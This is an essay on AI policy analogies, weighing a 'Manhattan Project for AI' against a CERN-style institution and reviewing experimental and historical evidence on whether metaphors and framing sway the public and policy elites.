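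Federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to AI research by July 2026 (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). By October the Genesis Mission had 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The latest large awards came to $159 million (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). Companies had promised another $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to models (Wilkinson, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, 2026).

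Wilkinson reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, which is less than the four technology companies plan to invest every six hours. Even if agencies spent their whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about 0.016% of GDP, or a twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

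Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it was "limited by funding" and called it "a decade-long endeavor". According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he also disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to the mission. If the reports are right, some of the mission's funding is not new. Supporting hundreds of projects with many different users may be a good way to fund science, but it has little in common with an army's effort to build one bomb.

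### The case for a real one

Supporters of a more literal Manhattan Project want the government to bring companies together and protect their work. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". He imagined contracts with AI companies and pointed out that the original project had also used contractors.

DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant at Hanford, which weakens the objection that AI belongs to private companies. But DuPont agreed to a profit of one dollar and had no other customers for plutonium. An AI company under contract would want to keep selling its models, and the government would have to decide whether to allow it.

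Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of people losing control of AGI. He acknowledged risks, but said, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability". That is a reason to prefer one owner to another, but it doesn't help if neither can control the system.

CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* bases its case on security. It credits the army with having "built the secret cities" and "secured the facilities" where the scientists worked, and argues that the army should again be the "prime integrator" of science and defence. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by about 2026 or 2027 officials would be asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He thought the discovery of Chinese spies in American AI companies might help prompt the question.

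Spying is a good reason for the government to get involved, because a private company can't easily defend itself against a foreign intelligence service. It is a weaker reason for the government to take over the research. The Pentagon already sets security rules for companies that build fighter aircraft, and it could do the same for companies that hold valuable model weights.

Some people who like the comparison don't want the government to build secret cities. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons are the value of talent and steady research funding, and that China is the one applying them. Many of the physicists at Los Alamos were refugees from Europe, so on this reading the project is a reason to grant visas and fund university research.

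### A race with no finish line

The original Manhattan Project was supposed to be a race against Germany. But the German army had given up on building a bomb in 1942, and by late 1944 American investigators had found no serious German bomb programme. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned this, but almost everyone else stayed. An article in Common Dreams uses this history to argue against an AI Manhattan Project. The scientists couldn't have known in 1942 that Germany had given up, but the history suggests that a government starting a crash programme because of a rival should decide in advance what it will do if the rival turns out to be far behind.

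A bomb gives a clear sign that it works. In 1949 American and British aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet test on paper filters, though some senior officials in Washington still didn't want to believe it. The Modern War Institute points out that superintelligence would probably leave no such trace, and even the country that built it might take a while to realise it had done so.

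The commission's definition of AGI sets two different standards. It describes systems that are "as good as or better than" people, but also says they would surpass the best human minds at every task. A model could easily meet the first standard and fail the second. Congress would then have to decide whether to end the project or keep paying for it, and the companies with the contracts would want it to continue.

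Rivals may also act before the project is finished. In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that an AI Manhattan Project assumes other countries will accept lasting inferiority. They expect countermeasures instead, and propose deterring such projects with threats of sabotage. Hiding the project would be difficult. Berg and Ho's version needs 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, and satellites can photograph a data centre that size. Soviet spies infiltrated even the original Manhattan Project, which predated satellites.

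Secrecy also does harm at home. The Common Dreams article says it "corrodes public trust". Zaidi and Dafoe, in a study that Hatz reviews, worry that secrecy can badly damage an organisation's own deliberation. Secrecy matters a great deal for AI because outside researchers find many of the faults in today's models. A government could keep model weights secret and still publish its safety test results, though people in a technological race tend to classify both.

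The historian Adam Tooze, a contributing editor at the Financial Times, argued in October 2026 that the Manhattan Project comparison gives a sanitised picture of the present. It is meant to sound urgent and dramatic but also reassuring. Los Alamos is reassuring presumably because a government was in charge and the project worked. Tooze thinks the real novelty of AI is that it came from the private sector, out of the same commercial logic that produced search engines and online advertising.

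Gibbons counts the Manhattan Project framing among the nuclear analogies that are steering AI policy "off course". She wants the US government to have more time to prepare. A crash programme would give it less, unless the programme also put officials in a position to slow down, which few supporters mention as a reason for having one.

### Does talk of an arms race create one?

On 9 January 2026 the US defence secretary signed a memo on how the armed forces should design their systems "in the AI arms race". Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the memo takes the race for granted, which turns a claim nobody can check into an order. But the memo was about military AI, for which "arms race" is fairly accurate. Hatz notes that even scholars who reject the phrase for AI in general accept that countries could have an arms race in military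 AI.

It is much less clear that the United States and China are racing to build AGI. Kuiken said he had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. This caution is sensible, but it also means that an intelligence report placing China well behind wouldn't count against the project.

Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if America slows down misread what Beijing can do. The missile gap was a similar mistake. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs soon showed that it had only a handful, but the United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. So a competition can continue after the belief that helped start it has been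 disproved. It is harder to say how much the phrase "missile gap" contributed to the buildup, because the air force and its suppliers had their own reasons to want missiles.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could lead developers to neglect safety even if nobody was racing. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Companies have a commercial motive for spending $740 billion and would probably spend most of it whatever officials called the competition. The metaphor more visibly affects debates about a pause, whose supporters now have to explain why China wouldn't win.

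Governments may also be competing for prestige. Hatz describes a study by Barnhart that uses the US-Soviet space race to make this point about AI. If prestige is the governments' goal, Apollo is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project. The race to the Moon had a definite end, and losing it did the Soviet Union no great harm.

### The same money, with more members

CERN, the particle physics laboratory, is the usual model for people who want a large public project without the secrecy. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, and the "N" stands for "nuclear", so it comes from the same period and branch of physics as the bomb. Under its convention, it shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. Members contribute according to their national income, so small countries can share machines they could not afford alone.

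| | Manhattan Project for AI | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One government and its contractors | Several governments |
| Secrecy | Secret unless there is a reason to publish | Public unless there is a reason for secrecy |
| Purpose | To get a decisive capability before a rival | To share research and its costs |
| Main users | Military and intelligence agencies | Scientists, public services and companies |
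| Likely trouble | Sabotage or a matching project | Slow decisions and arguments over who pays |

In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council that would pool resources as CERN does. In November 2025 the Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) as a pilot with €107 million. RAISE is a network that helps scientists use AI and has no large central laboratory. It looks a lot like the Genesis Mission, although Genesis was compared to the Manhattan Project and RAISE to CERN. Helping scientists use AI is popular and fairly cheap, and neither programme has required a government to take anything away from an AI company.

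*Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a much larger institution to develop advanced, trustworthy general-purpose AI. Countries outside the EU, such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, could join. It would cost roughly €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. That is about €10 billion or more a year, several times what CERN costs but a small fraction of what the largest American companies invest.

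A project like this would be multinational but not neutral. Because it aims partly to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology companies, officials in Washington or Beijing could reasonably see it as a third competitor. In 2023, Gary Marcus suggested to the Senate a CERN for AI that would instead work on safety, which rivals have more reason to share.

Openness would be harder to maintain in a CERN for AI than in particle physics, because people could misuse a powerful model's published weights but can't do much damage with a measurement of the Higgs boson. A CERN for AI that reached the frontier would have to keep some of its work secret, even from some of the scientists whose taxes had paid for it. It would also have to choose its members carefully. Even CERN, whose results have no military use, ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine.

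## Do metaphors change which policies people prefer?

Metaphors can change which policies people prefer, but usually not by much. The best-known experiment found a large effect, but later tests found a much smaller one or none. Researchers have also tested a few descriptions of AI on members of the public, who may not react as officials do. None of these studies seems to have compared the effects of describing AI as a nuclear weapon, a parrot and an alien mind.

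### Crime as a beast or a virus

The crime experiment that Maas cites comes from Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Metaphors We Think With* (2011). The researchers gave 485 students at two Californian universities a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The other half read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. The crime figures were the same in both versions.

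The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Two people who didn't know which version each student had read sorted the answers into enforcement, such as more police and harsher sentences, and social reform, such as better schools and less poverty. Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. Most students proposed enforcement under either metaphor, and switching the metaphor changed about one answer in six.

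Thibodeau and Boroditsky also asked the students to underline the part of the report that had influenced them most. Most underlined the crime figures, and only 3% picked the metaphor. Many of them were probably right, since most students would have given the same answer with either metaphor, but the metaphor seems to have swayed some without their noticing.

Further online experiments tested how the effect works. Changing a single word in the report was enough to shift preferences. When the report called crime a "beast", 71% favoured enforcement, compared with 54% when it called crime a "virus". Thinking of a synonym for one of those words before reading a report that contained neither made no difference. The metaphor also affected which topics people chose to investigate. Of those who had read "beast", 40% picked the police or prisons, compared with 22% of those who had read "virus". That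 effect disappeared when the metaphor came in the last sentence of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read next.

These experiments compared the two metaphors with each other but not with a plain description in the same test, so they couldn't clearly show whether "beast" had pushed people towards enforcement or "virus" had pushed them away from it.

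### The dispute over neighbourhood watch

*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies instead of proposing their own. *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers, 2014) then reported four experiments based on that study, one in Dutch and three in English. The researchers added a version that called crime "a problem". They also removed other figurative phrases, such as the city's weakened "defense systems", from half the texts in case these had strengthened the metaphor's effect.

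People chose much the same policies whether they read crime described as a "beast", a "virus" or a "problem", even in the last experiment, which had 1,026 participants so that it could detect a small effect. Reading about crime at all did seem to matter. In the two experiments that also asked for people's views beforehand, support for enforcement rose after every version of the text. Some of that rise may come from a change in the questions, though, because people first ranked policies for their country's ten top cities and then for the city in the report.

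In their reply, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, argued that Steen and colleagues had put one of the five policies in the wrong category. The policy was to develop neighbourhood watch programmes and do more community outreach. In an earlier survey, people had rated it 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). By 2014 the average rating had dropped to 37. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined part of the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues with a new one of their own, for a total of 876 people. The result depends on how one counts that single policy:

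| Neighbourhood watch counts as | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement (older ratings) | 54% | 61% |
| Reform (2014 ratings) | 34% | 30% |

The newer ratings are a good reason to prefer the second row. But the older ratings came from only 35 people, and the finding is not very solid because it reverses when one item changes category.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky's other new experiment is more convincing because it left out neighbourhood watch. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education with after-school programmes. Of those who had read "beast", 61% chose patrols, compared with 53% of those who had read "virus". That gap of about 8 points is less than half the original one and was only just statistically significant by the usual test. Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 points in the same experiment,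 whereas Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reported in 2011 that the metaphor mattered more than party.

*A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning* also found a difference between "beast" and "virus". It didn't matter whether the text said that crime was a beast or only that it was like one. Together, the crime studies suggest that the effect is real but considerably smaller than the famous percentages imply.

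### How large the average effect is

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 91 experiments on political topics, with 34,783 participants in total, which makes it a better guide than any one experiment. It included only experiments that compared a metaphorical message with a non-metaphorical one, so it left out the 2011 crime study but included the four experiments by Steen and colleagues.

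The average effect was 0.11 on a measure called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average with the metaphor − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how widely people's answers are spread. Suppose people rate their support for licensing AI developers from 0 to 100, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. An effect of 0.11 would then raise the average by:

0.11 × 25 ≈ 3 points

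If someone exactly in the middle of the group moved by that much, they would pass about 4% of the others. A shift of that size could matter in a close referendum, but it wouldn't turn many opponents of licensing into supporters.

Experiments that changed only the wording had an average effect of 0.04, or 1 point on the same scale. The effect was 0.22 in experiments where a broader comparison organised the message, for example by treating an election as a game and focusing on who was ahead. But an article about who is ahead also gives readers different information from one about the candidates' policies, so the metaphor may not account for all of the larger effect.

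Brugman and colleagues found that metaphors had a larger effect on beliefs (0.29), such as who is to blame for a problem, than on attitudes (0.10), which include policy preferences. They found no clear effect on what people intended to do. A metaphor for AI may therefore change what people believe about it more easily than which laws they want. The effect sizes may also be too high, because there were some signs that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. The average effect was 0.13 in journal articles but 0.05 in dissertations, conference papers and a book chapter.

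An older meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, also found a small average correlation, 0.07, between using a metaphor and changing attitudes. The correlation rose to 0.42 when a message used a single, novel metaphor early on to describe something familiar. Comparisons used to explain frontier AI rarely meet those conditions. "Black box" is no longer novel, and most people aren't familiar with how AI models work.

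### Human-like wording and a nuclear warning

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to testing metaphors for AI, which took place in the first half of 2026 and analysed answers from 815 Americans. Most of them read excerpts from articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to buy or watch. Some read a version with human-like wording, which said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read a plainer version that referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them".

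Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. The human-like wording made little or no difference. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the combined results were more likely if the wording had no meaningful effect, and the remaining outcome was inconclusive. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who worries that words like "think" mislead the public, at least after a single reading. But using a few such words in an article is much milder than calling AI a "creature", as Jack Clark has.

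A separate group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including a warning that AI may "soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, though the result on testing is less certain because those questions were different the second time. The amount of responsibility they assigned to developers changed little or not at all. The result for losing control of AI was inconclusive.

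The nuclear comparison was a small part of those articles, so Hou and colleagues can't tell whether it contributed to the change. They also didn't ask participants which laws they wanted. A proper test would give different groups the same article with only the comparison changed, then ask about licences, treaties and bans. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the main AI metaphors.

### Warnings of extinction and concern about present harms

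Stressing AI's risks or benefits is also framing, but it doesn't require a metaphor. The difference matters because some of the most impressive results in framing research don't involve metaphors. A review of the field by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) describes a classic experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When told that a programme would save 200 of them for certain, 72% of participants preferred it to a gamble with the same average result, but only 22% did when told that 400 would die under the same programme. In a study of metaphors that the review also covers, people were only about 10% more likely to choose the answer that matched the metaphor.

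Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, studied framing by risk and benefit to test the complaint that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. In three experiments in 2024, they recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate problems such as bias, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines.

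The extinction headlines made people rate AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing a catastrophe, on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce worry about present harms. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this didn't replicate in a larger experiment the following month. Even after reading about extinction, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophic ones.

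Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence that members of the public can worry about both kinds of harm at once. They are weaker evidence about a legislature, where time is limited. A committee that uses its only AI hearing of the year for extinction can't use it for deepfakes, even if every member cares about both. The experiments measured concern, so they wouldn't detect this distraction.

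### The metaphors people choose for themselves

For *From tools to thieves* (2025), researchers spent a year asking a representative sample of Americans for their own metaphors for AI and collected more than 12,000 responses. They identified 20 common metaphors, including a tool, a brain and a thief, and measured how warm, competent and human-like each response made AI sound. Together, the metaphors and these measures accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust in AI and slightly less of the variation in their willingness to use it.

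The relationship is fairly strong for a survey of opinions, but it doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust. An illustrator may both distrust AI and call it a thief because she has lost work to an image generator, and persuading her to call it a tool wouldn't change that loss. Trust could also influence the choice of metaphor, with people who already trust AI choosing friendly words to describe it.

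Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning metaphors at random. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), people planned a trip with what they thought was a chatbot, after seeing one of four metaphors for it or none. The chatbot was actually a human, so it was competent whichever metaphor they saw. People rated it better when the metaphor had led them to expect less. Metaphors can therefore affect how people judge an AI product, but the experiment didn't ask about regulation.

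### Prior opinions, competing frames and time

People who already have an opinion tend to keep it. In the first American experiment by Steen and colleagues, people who put an enforcement policy first before reading the report had 14 times the odds of putting one first afterward, compared with people who had not. In the 2011 crime experiments, the answers of Democrats and independents matched the metaphor 63% of the time. Republicans' answers matched it 49% of the time, about what one would expect if the metaphor had no effect on them.

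Many people have no settled view on how to license an AI model, so a metaphor may sway them more easily. But Brugman and colleagues found that broad metaphorical frames had about half as much effect on topics in science and education as on other topics.

Competing frames also weaken each other. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing, with or without metaphors. On average, framing had a medium-sized effect on attitudes and a negligible effect on behaviour. The effect on attitudes was small in the more realistic experiments where people saw competing frames. Flusberg and colleagues give an example of such competition. The Economist posted that Americans like the US Postal Service "despite billions in losses", framing it as a business. A reader replied that it is a service, and that nobody says the military loses money. People at the Senate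 hearing in May 2023 also heard more than one comparison.

Most framing experiments measure opinions within minutes of reading. When a study measured opinions several times, Brugman and colleagues used only the first result, so their average describes the immediate effect. Political scientists who question people again days or weeks later usually find that the frame's effect has faded.

Hou and colleagues warn that an effect too small to detect after one reading might build up with repetition. An official who hears about an "arms race" every week for years has had far more exposure than a student who reads one paragraph about Addison, and these experiments don't show how that much exposure affects people.

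## Are policy elites swayed by framing?

Policy elites are legislators, their staff, officials, diplomats and the experts who advise them. In experiments on subjects other than AI, they have mostly responded to framing much as everyone else does, although their knowledge of policy and need to defend their decisions might seem to make them harder to sway than the students and online volunteers in most metaphor experiments. Nobody seems to have tested a metaphor for AI on policy elites, so claims that "arms race" or "black box" changed officials' minds rest on indirect evidence.

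### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

Schiff and Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, published the most direct experiment in 2023 as *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021 they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Each legislator received one of six versions of the email at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI that December.

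Some versions of the email told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. Some emails stressed AI's economic and geopolitical importance, while others stressed its social and ethical effects. For comparison, some legislators received only basic background on the think tank and a link to its website. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet and who registered for or attended the webinar.

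The stories increased engagement by 30% relative to the background email, and expert information worked about as well. For example, if 10 in every 100 legislators had responded to the background email, 13 would have responded to a story. Emails with an ethical framing did as well as those with an economic one, regardless of the legislator's party.

The 30% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it reflects only that an email about AI did better than one about a think tank. Most people would find a wrongful arrest more interesting than an organisation's description of itself. The fairer comparisons, of stories with fact sheets and of the ethical frame with the economic one, found no noticeable difference. The experiment is therefore some evidence against the idea that getting a legislator's attention depends on finding the right frame.

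Clicks aren't evidence of what legislators want to do, because someone might click on a story they disagree with, and the person clicking might be an aide. Schiff and Schiff didn't ask which laws the legislators favoured. They also varied the subject and the type of evidence rather than what the emails compared AI to, so the experiment can't show whether a metaphor would have worked.

Legislators engaged much more if their legislature had more staff and resources, or if their state had not yet passed a law on AI. Those in states without an AI law may be the most open to a new analogy, but there are fewer of them than in 2021, and few legislators can now be hearing about AI for the first time.

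### Lives saved and lives lost

Researchers have tested politicians and officials more thoroughly on a different kind of framing. They used the disease problem, in which people tend to prefer a guaranteed outcome when the options are described in lives saved, and a gamble when they are described in deaths. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave it to members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, 2017). Banuri, Dercon and Gauri gave it to staff at the World Bank and Britain's former Department for International Development (DfID) (*Biased Policy Professionals*, 2019).

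In the version for aid staff, a disease was about to infect 12,000 people, and staff chose between saving 4,000 for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. Half of the staff read the options as numbers of people saved, and the rest read them as numbers of deaths.

The figures for politicians and citizens come from *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives*, the supplement to the study by Sheffer and colleagues:

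| Group | Chose the gamble after reading about lives saved | Chose the gamble after reading about deaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,557 citizens of the three countries | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| 154 members of parliament | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| 2,591 World Bank and DfID staff | 22% | 65% | 43 points |

The difference between the politicians' 39 points and the citizens' 35 could easily be due to chance, since there were only 154 politicians. But nothing in the results suggests that politicians are less susceptible to this effect. Sheffer and colleagues also found that politicians stuck more firmly than citizens to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. This might matter for AI, because comparing a new AI licence with drug approval makes the licence sound like something the government already does.

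Relevant expertise didn't help the aid staff either. The framing effect remained when Banuri and colleagues controlled for whether people had studied economics or development and whether they worked on health. They also asked 81 DfID professionals at a retreat for economists to answer alone in the morning and again in pairs in the afternoon, and discussion did not reduce the effect.

Expertise helped more in another of their experiments, where the question had a right answer. Staff looked at a small table of results and said what it showed. When the table was about a skin cream, 65% read it correctly, but only 45% did when the same numbers were about the minimum wage. People were more likely to misread the minimum wage table if the right answer conflicted with their views on inequality. Economists did better with both tables. Working in pairs raised accuracy by 12%, though some of that gain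 may have come from seeing the problem a second time.

Banuri and colleagues suspect that discussion helps when one person can show another the right answer, but the disease problem has no right answer. Comparisons for AI raise some questions that have right answers and some that don't. An engineer can tell a minister that a model's weights are easier to copy than plutonium. But calculation can't settle how much risk the minister should accept, and on that question an expert may be as sensitive to wording as anyone.

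Wording may not fully explain the effect on aid staff. The version about lives saved didn't say what would happen to the other 8,000 people, and a reader could assume that some would recover. Results from the disease problem suggest that politicians react to framing roughly as citizens do, so a metaphor would probably shift their views much less than the wording of the disease problem shifted their choices.

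### When neither group moves

In a 2022 meta-analysis, Harvard political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 162 results from studies that gave the same experiment to ordinary people and to elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. After he corrected for the large number of tests, the two groups' responses differed significantly in only 19 cases, or 12%.

Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked this result in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. They removed 23 unsuitable cases, such as those whose treatment was a placebo or unrelated to politics, and combined others that were very similar. The share of significant differences rose to 23%, which still mostly supports Kertzer's conclusion.

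They also found that only 28 of the treatments had clearly affected the public, and only 30 had clearly affected the elites. This is a more serious problem, because the two groups will look alike if a treatment affects neither of them. Among the 28 treatments that did affect the public, elites responded significantly differently in 43% of cases.

That doesn't show that elites are harder to sway, because the analysis measured the size of each difference but not its direction. Selecting the treatments that worked on the public also exaggerates the differences somewhat. Some of those treatments will have looked strong partly by luck, which is unlikely to recur in the elite sample.

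The similarity between officials and the public seems firmest for well-known psychological biases, including the disease problem. When Guntermann and Lenz excluded these, the share of significant differences rose from 23% to 30%. Metaphors are not in that category, so it is less safe to assume that both groups respond to them alike.

Kertzer also compared the foreign policy opinions of American leaders and the public between 1975 and 2018. Their opinions were much more similar once he adjusted for demographic differences. His abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020), attributes many of the gaps to who elites are "rather than to elites' domain-specific expertise". Marginal Revolution concludes that elites argue from their class and demographic biases, which makes expertise less valuable. That conclusion goes too far, because two people can hold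 the same opinion for better or worse reasons, and the economists in the aid study read the data more accurately.

### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

Historians can follow a comparison through months of real decisions, while an experiment usually lasts a few minutes. The best-known attempt is *Analogies at War* (Khong, 1992), a study of how President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of American troops to the South.

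They had three main comparisons to draw on. In Korea, American-led forces had driven back a communist invasion in 1950, but China joined the war when those forces advanced towards its border. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, which encouraged him. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Vietnamese communists had captured a French base and effectively ended French rule.

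Each comparison suggested a policy. Munich implied that giving way would bring a bigger war later, and Henry Cabot Lodge, who was about to return to Saigon as ambassador, made that argument at a White House meeting in July 1965. George Ball, the under secretary of state, thought America would end up like the French and should get out. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, answered him with a memo on why America's position in 1965 differed from France's in 1954. Ball had already attacked the Korean comparison in a memo of October 1964, pointing out that South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had a weak government and was fighting an insurgency.

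Khong argues that leaders use analogies to think as well as to persuade. Analogies help them judge what kind of situation they face, how much is at stake, what to do about it, whether the remedy will work, whether it is right and what might go wrong. American leaders used the Korean War in all these ways when they made decisions about Vietnam. The comparison made the conflict look like aggression by the North that American troops could stop, but it also made it seem possible that China would enter the war. It therefore counted against both withdrawing and an all-out attack on the North, which left gradual escalation.

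Khong's evidence came from interviews with former officials and from declassified records. The records matter because officials who use an analogy only to sell a decision have less reason to use it in private. One reviewer thought the book made a compelling case that officials used analogies to make decisions, "most notably in the process of rejecting options".

A sceptic can reply that officials chose the analogies that suited what they already wanted. Those who favoured the war tended to cite Korea or Munich, and Ball, its main opponent, cited Dien Bien Phu, as one would expect if their opinions came first. The use of these analogies in private doesn't rule this out, because officials also have to persuade one another. Ball had worked as a lawyer for the French during their war in Indochina, which could have given him both his opinion and his analogy. Johnson's advisers also had reasons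 to fear China that had nothing to do with Korea, since China bordered North Vietnam and had tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964.

Khong makes a stronger case about how America fought in Vietnam than about why it fought. Johnson had several motives for not abandoning South Vietnam, including the fear that voters would blame him for losing it, and these might have been enough without any analogy. But they don't explain as well why he chose gradual escalation over the alternatives. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) also holds that the Korean example helps explain both the intervention and the military options chosen. It adds that when Clark Clifford became defence secretary in 1968, nobody could explain the strategy to him, and the reasons for choosing those options seemed to have been forgotten.

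The same uncertainty affects the internet policy cases in Maas's survey for the Institute for Law & AI. A historian would want to know whether officials used the analogy before they settled on a policy, and whether it explains any detail of the policy that their interests don't.

### How Idaho came to regulate a black box

One of the better cases for answering those questions is a 2019 Idaho law on software that assesses whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reconstructs the debate from votes, hearings and speeches. Supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not.

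That argument went badly in a legislature with a large Republican majority. One representative denied that the bias existed, and the state's association of defence lawyers called the bill "a solution in search of a problem". Its Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then shifted his emphasis to the software's secrecy. "At a minimum we need to see inside the black box," he told the committee, which narrowly approved the bill. After an amendment removed the requirement to prove that the software was free of bias, the bill passed unanimously. It gave the public access to all documents about the software, with no exception for trade secrets.

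The phrase "black box" entered the debate before the amendment, and the final law matched it closely. But the bill's contents had changed as well as its description. A Republican who objected to requiring proof that there was no bias had a practical reason to prefer the new version, whatever it was called. The American Bail Coalition, which also used the phrase "black box technology", had a commercial interest because the software could help replace bail. The metaphor may have helped legislators see where they could agree, but we can't conclude from this case that they would have disagreed without it.

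Other states followed a similar pattern. In 2019, Illinois passed a bipartisan law requiring employers to tell candidates and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that made certain employers report the race of applicants. In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing split the parties completely. A stricter bill on facial recognition won some Republican votes the following year, after six academics testified for it. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators cooperate more easily when a bill presents AI as a new problem than when it ties AI to an old dispute such as racial justice.

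Their survey of state legislators is consistent with this. About three-quarters of Democrats and 70% of Republicans thought that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, but 67% of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. So a metaphor that convinces legislators of the risks may not get them to agree on a remedy. However, only 129 of 7,355 legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

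### Frames in Congress and in a state plan

If politicians picked up the public's way of talking about AI, changing public language would be a way to reach them. Daniel Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether they do, using 4.9 million public tweets about AI and 1,477 from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. He sorted the tweets by whether they discussed innovation, ethics or competition with other countries, then checked whether changes in the public's tweets came before changes in Congress's.

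More public discussion of AI predicted more discussion in Congress, as did public discussion of its economic side, but public discussion of ethics did not. Yet 28% of the congressional tweets mentioned ethics, compared with 5% of the public's, so Congress members' interest in it must have come from somewhere else. Schiff cautions that his methods can do little to establish causes. Members of Congress also posted little more than one tweet about AI a day in total, so he could have missed a real influence.

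Officials can also adopt a frame without the policies that usually go with it. An earlier study, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023), examined 63 federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020. Ethical language was common in them but often didn't lead to specific proposals. Some documents treated trustworthy AI mainly as a way to get more consumers to use the technology. A government could therefore adopt a campaigner's ethical language and still write a policy to promote innovation.

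In *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine policymakers on North Carolina's AI Leadership Council about their reasoning, five before the state published its AI plan in July 2026 and four afterwards. One member described AI as a race, saying that "the first states to organize are the ones who are going to win". Another called it "an energy and a land use discussion", which would make planning officials as important as anyone who understands software.

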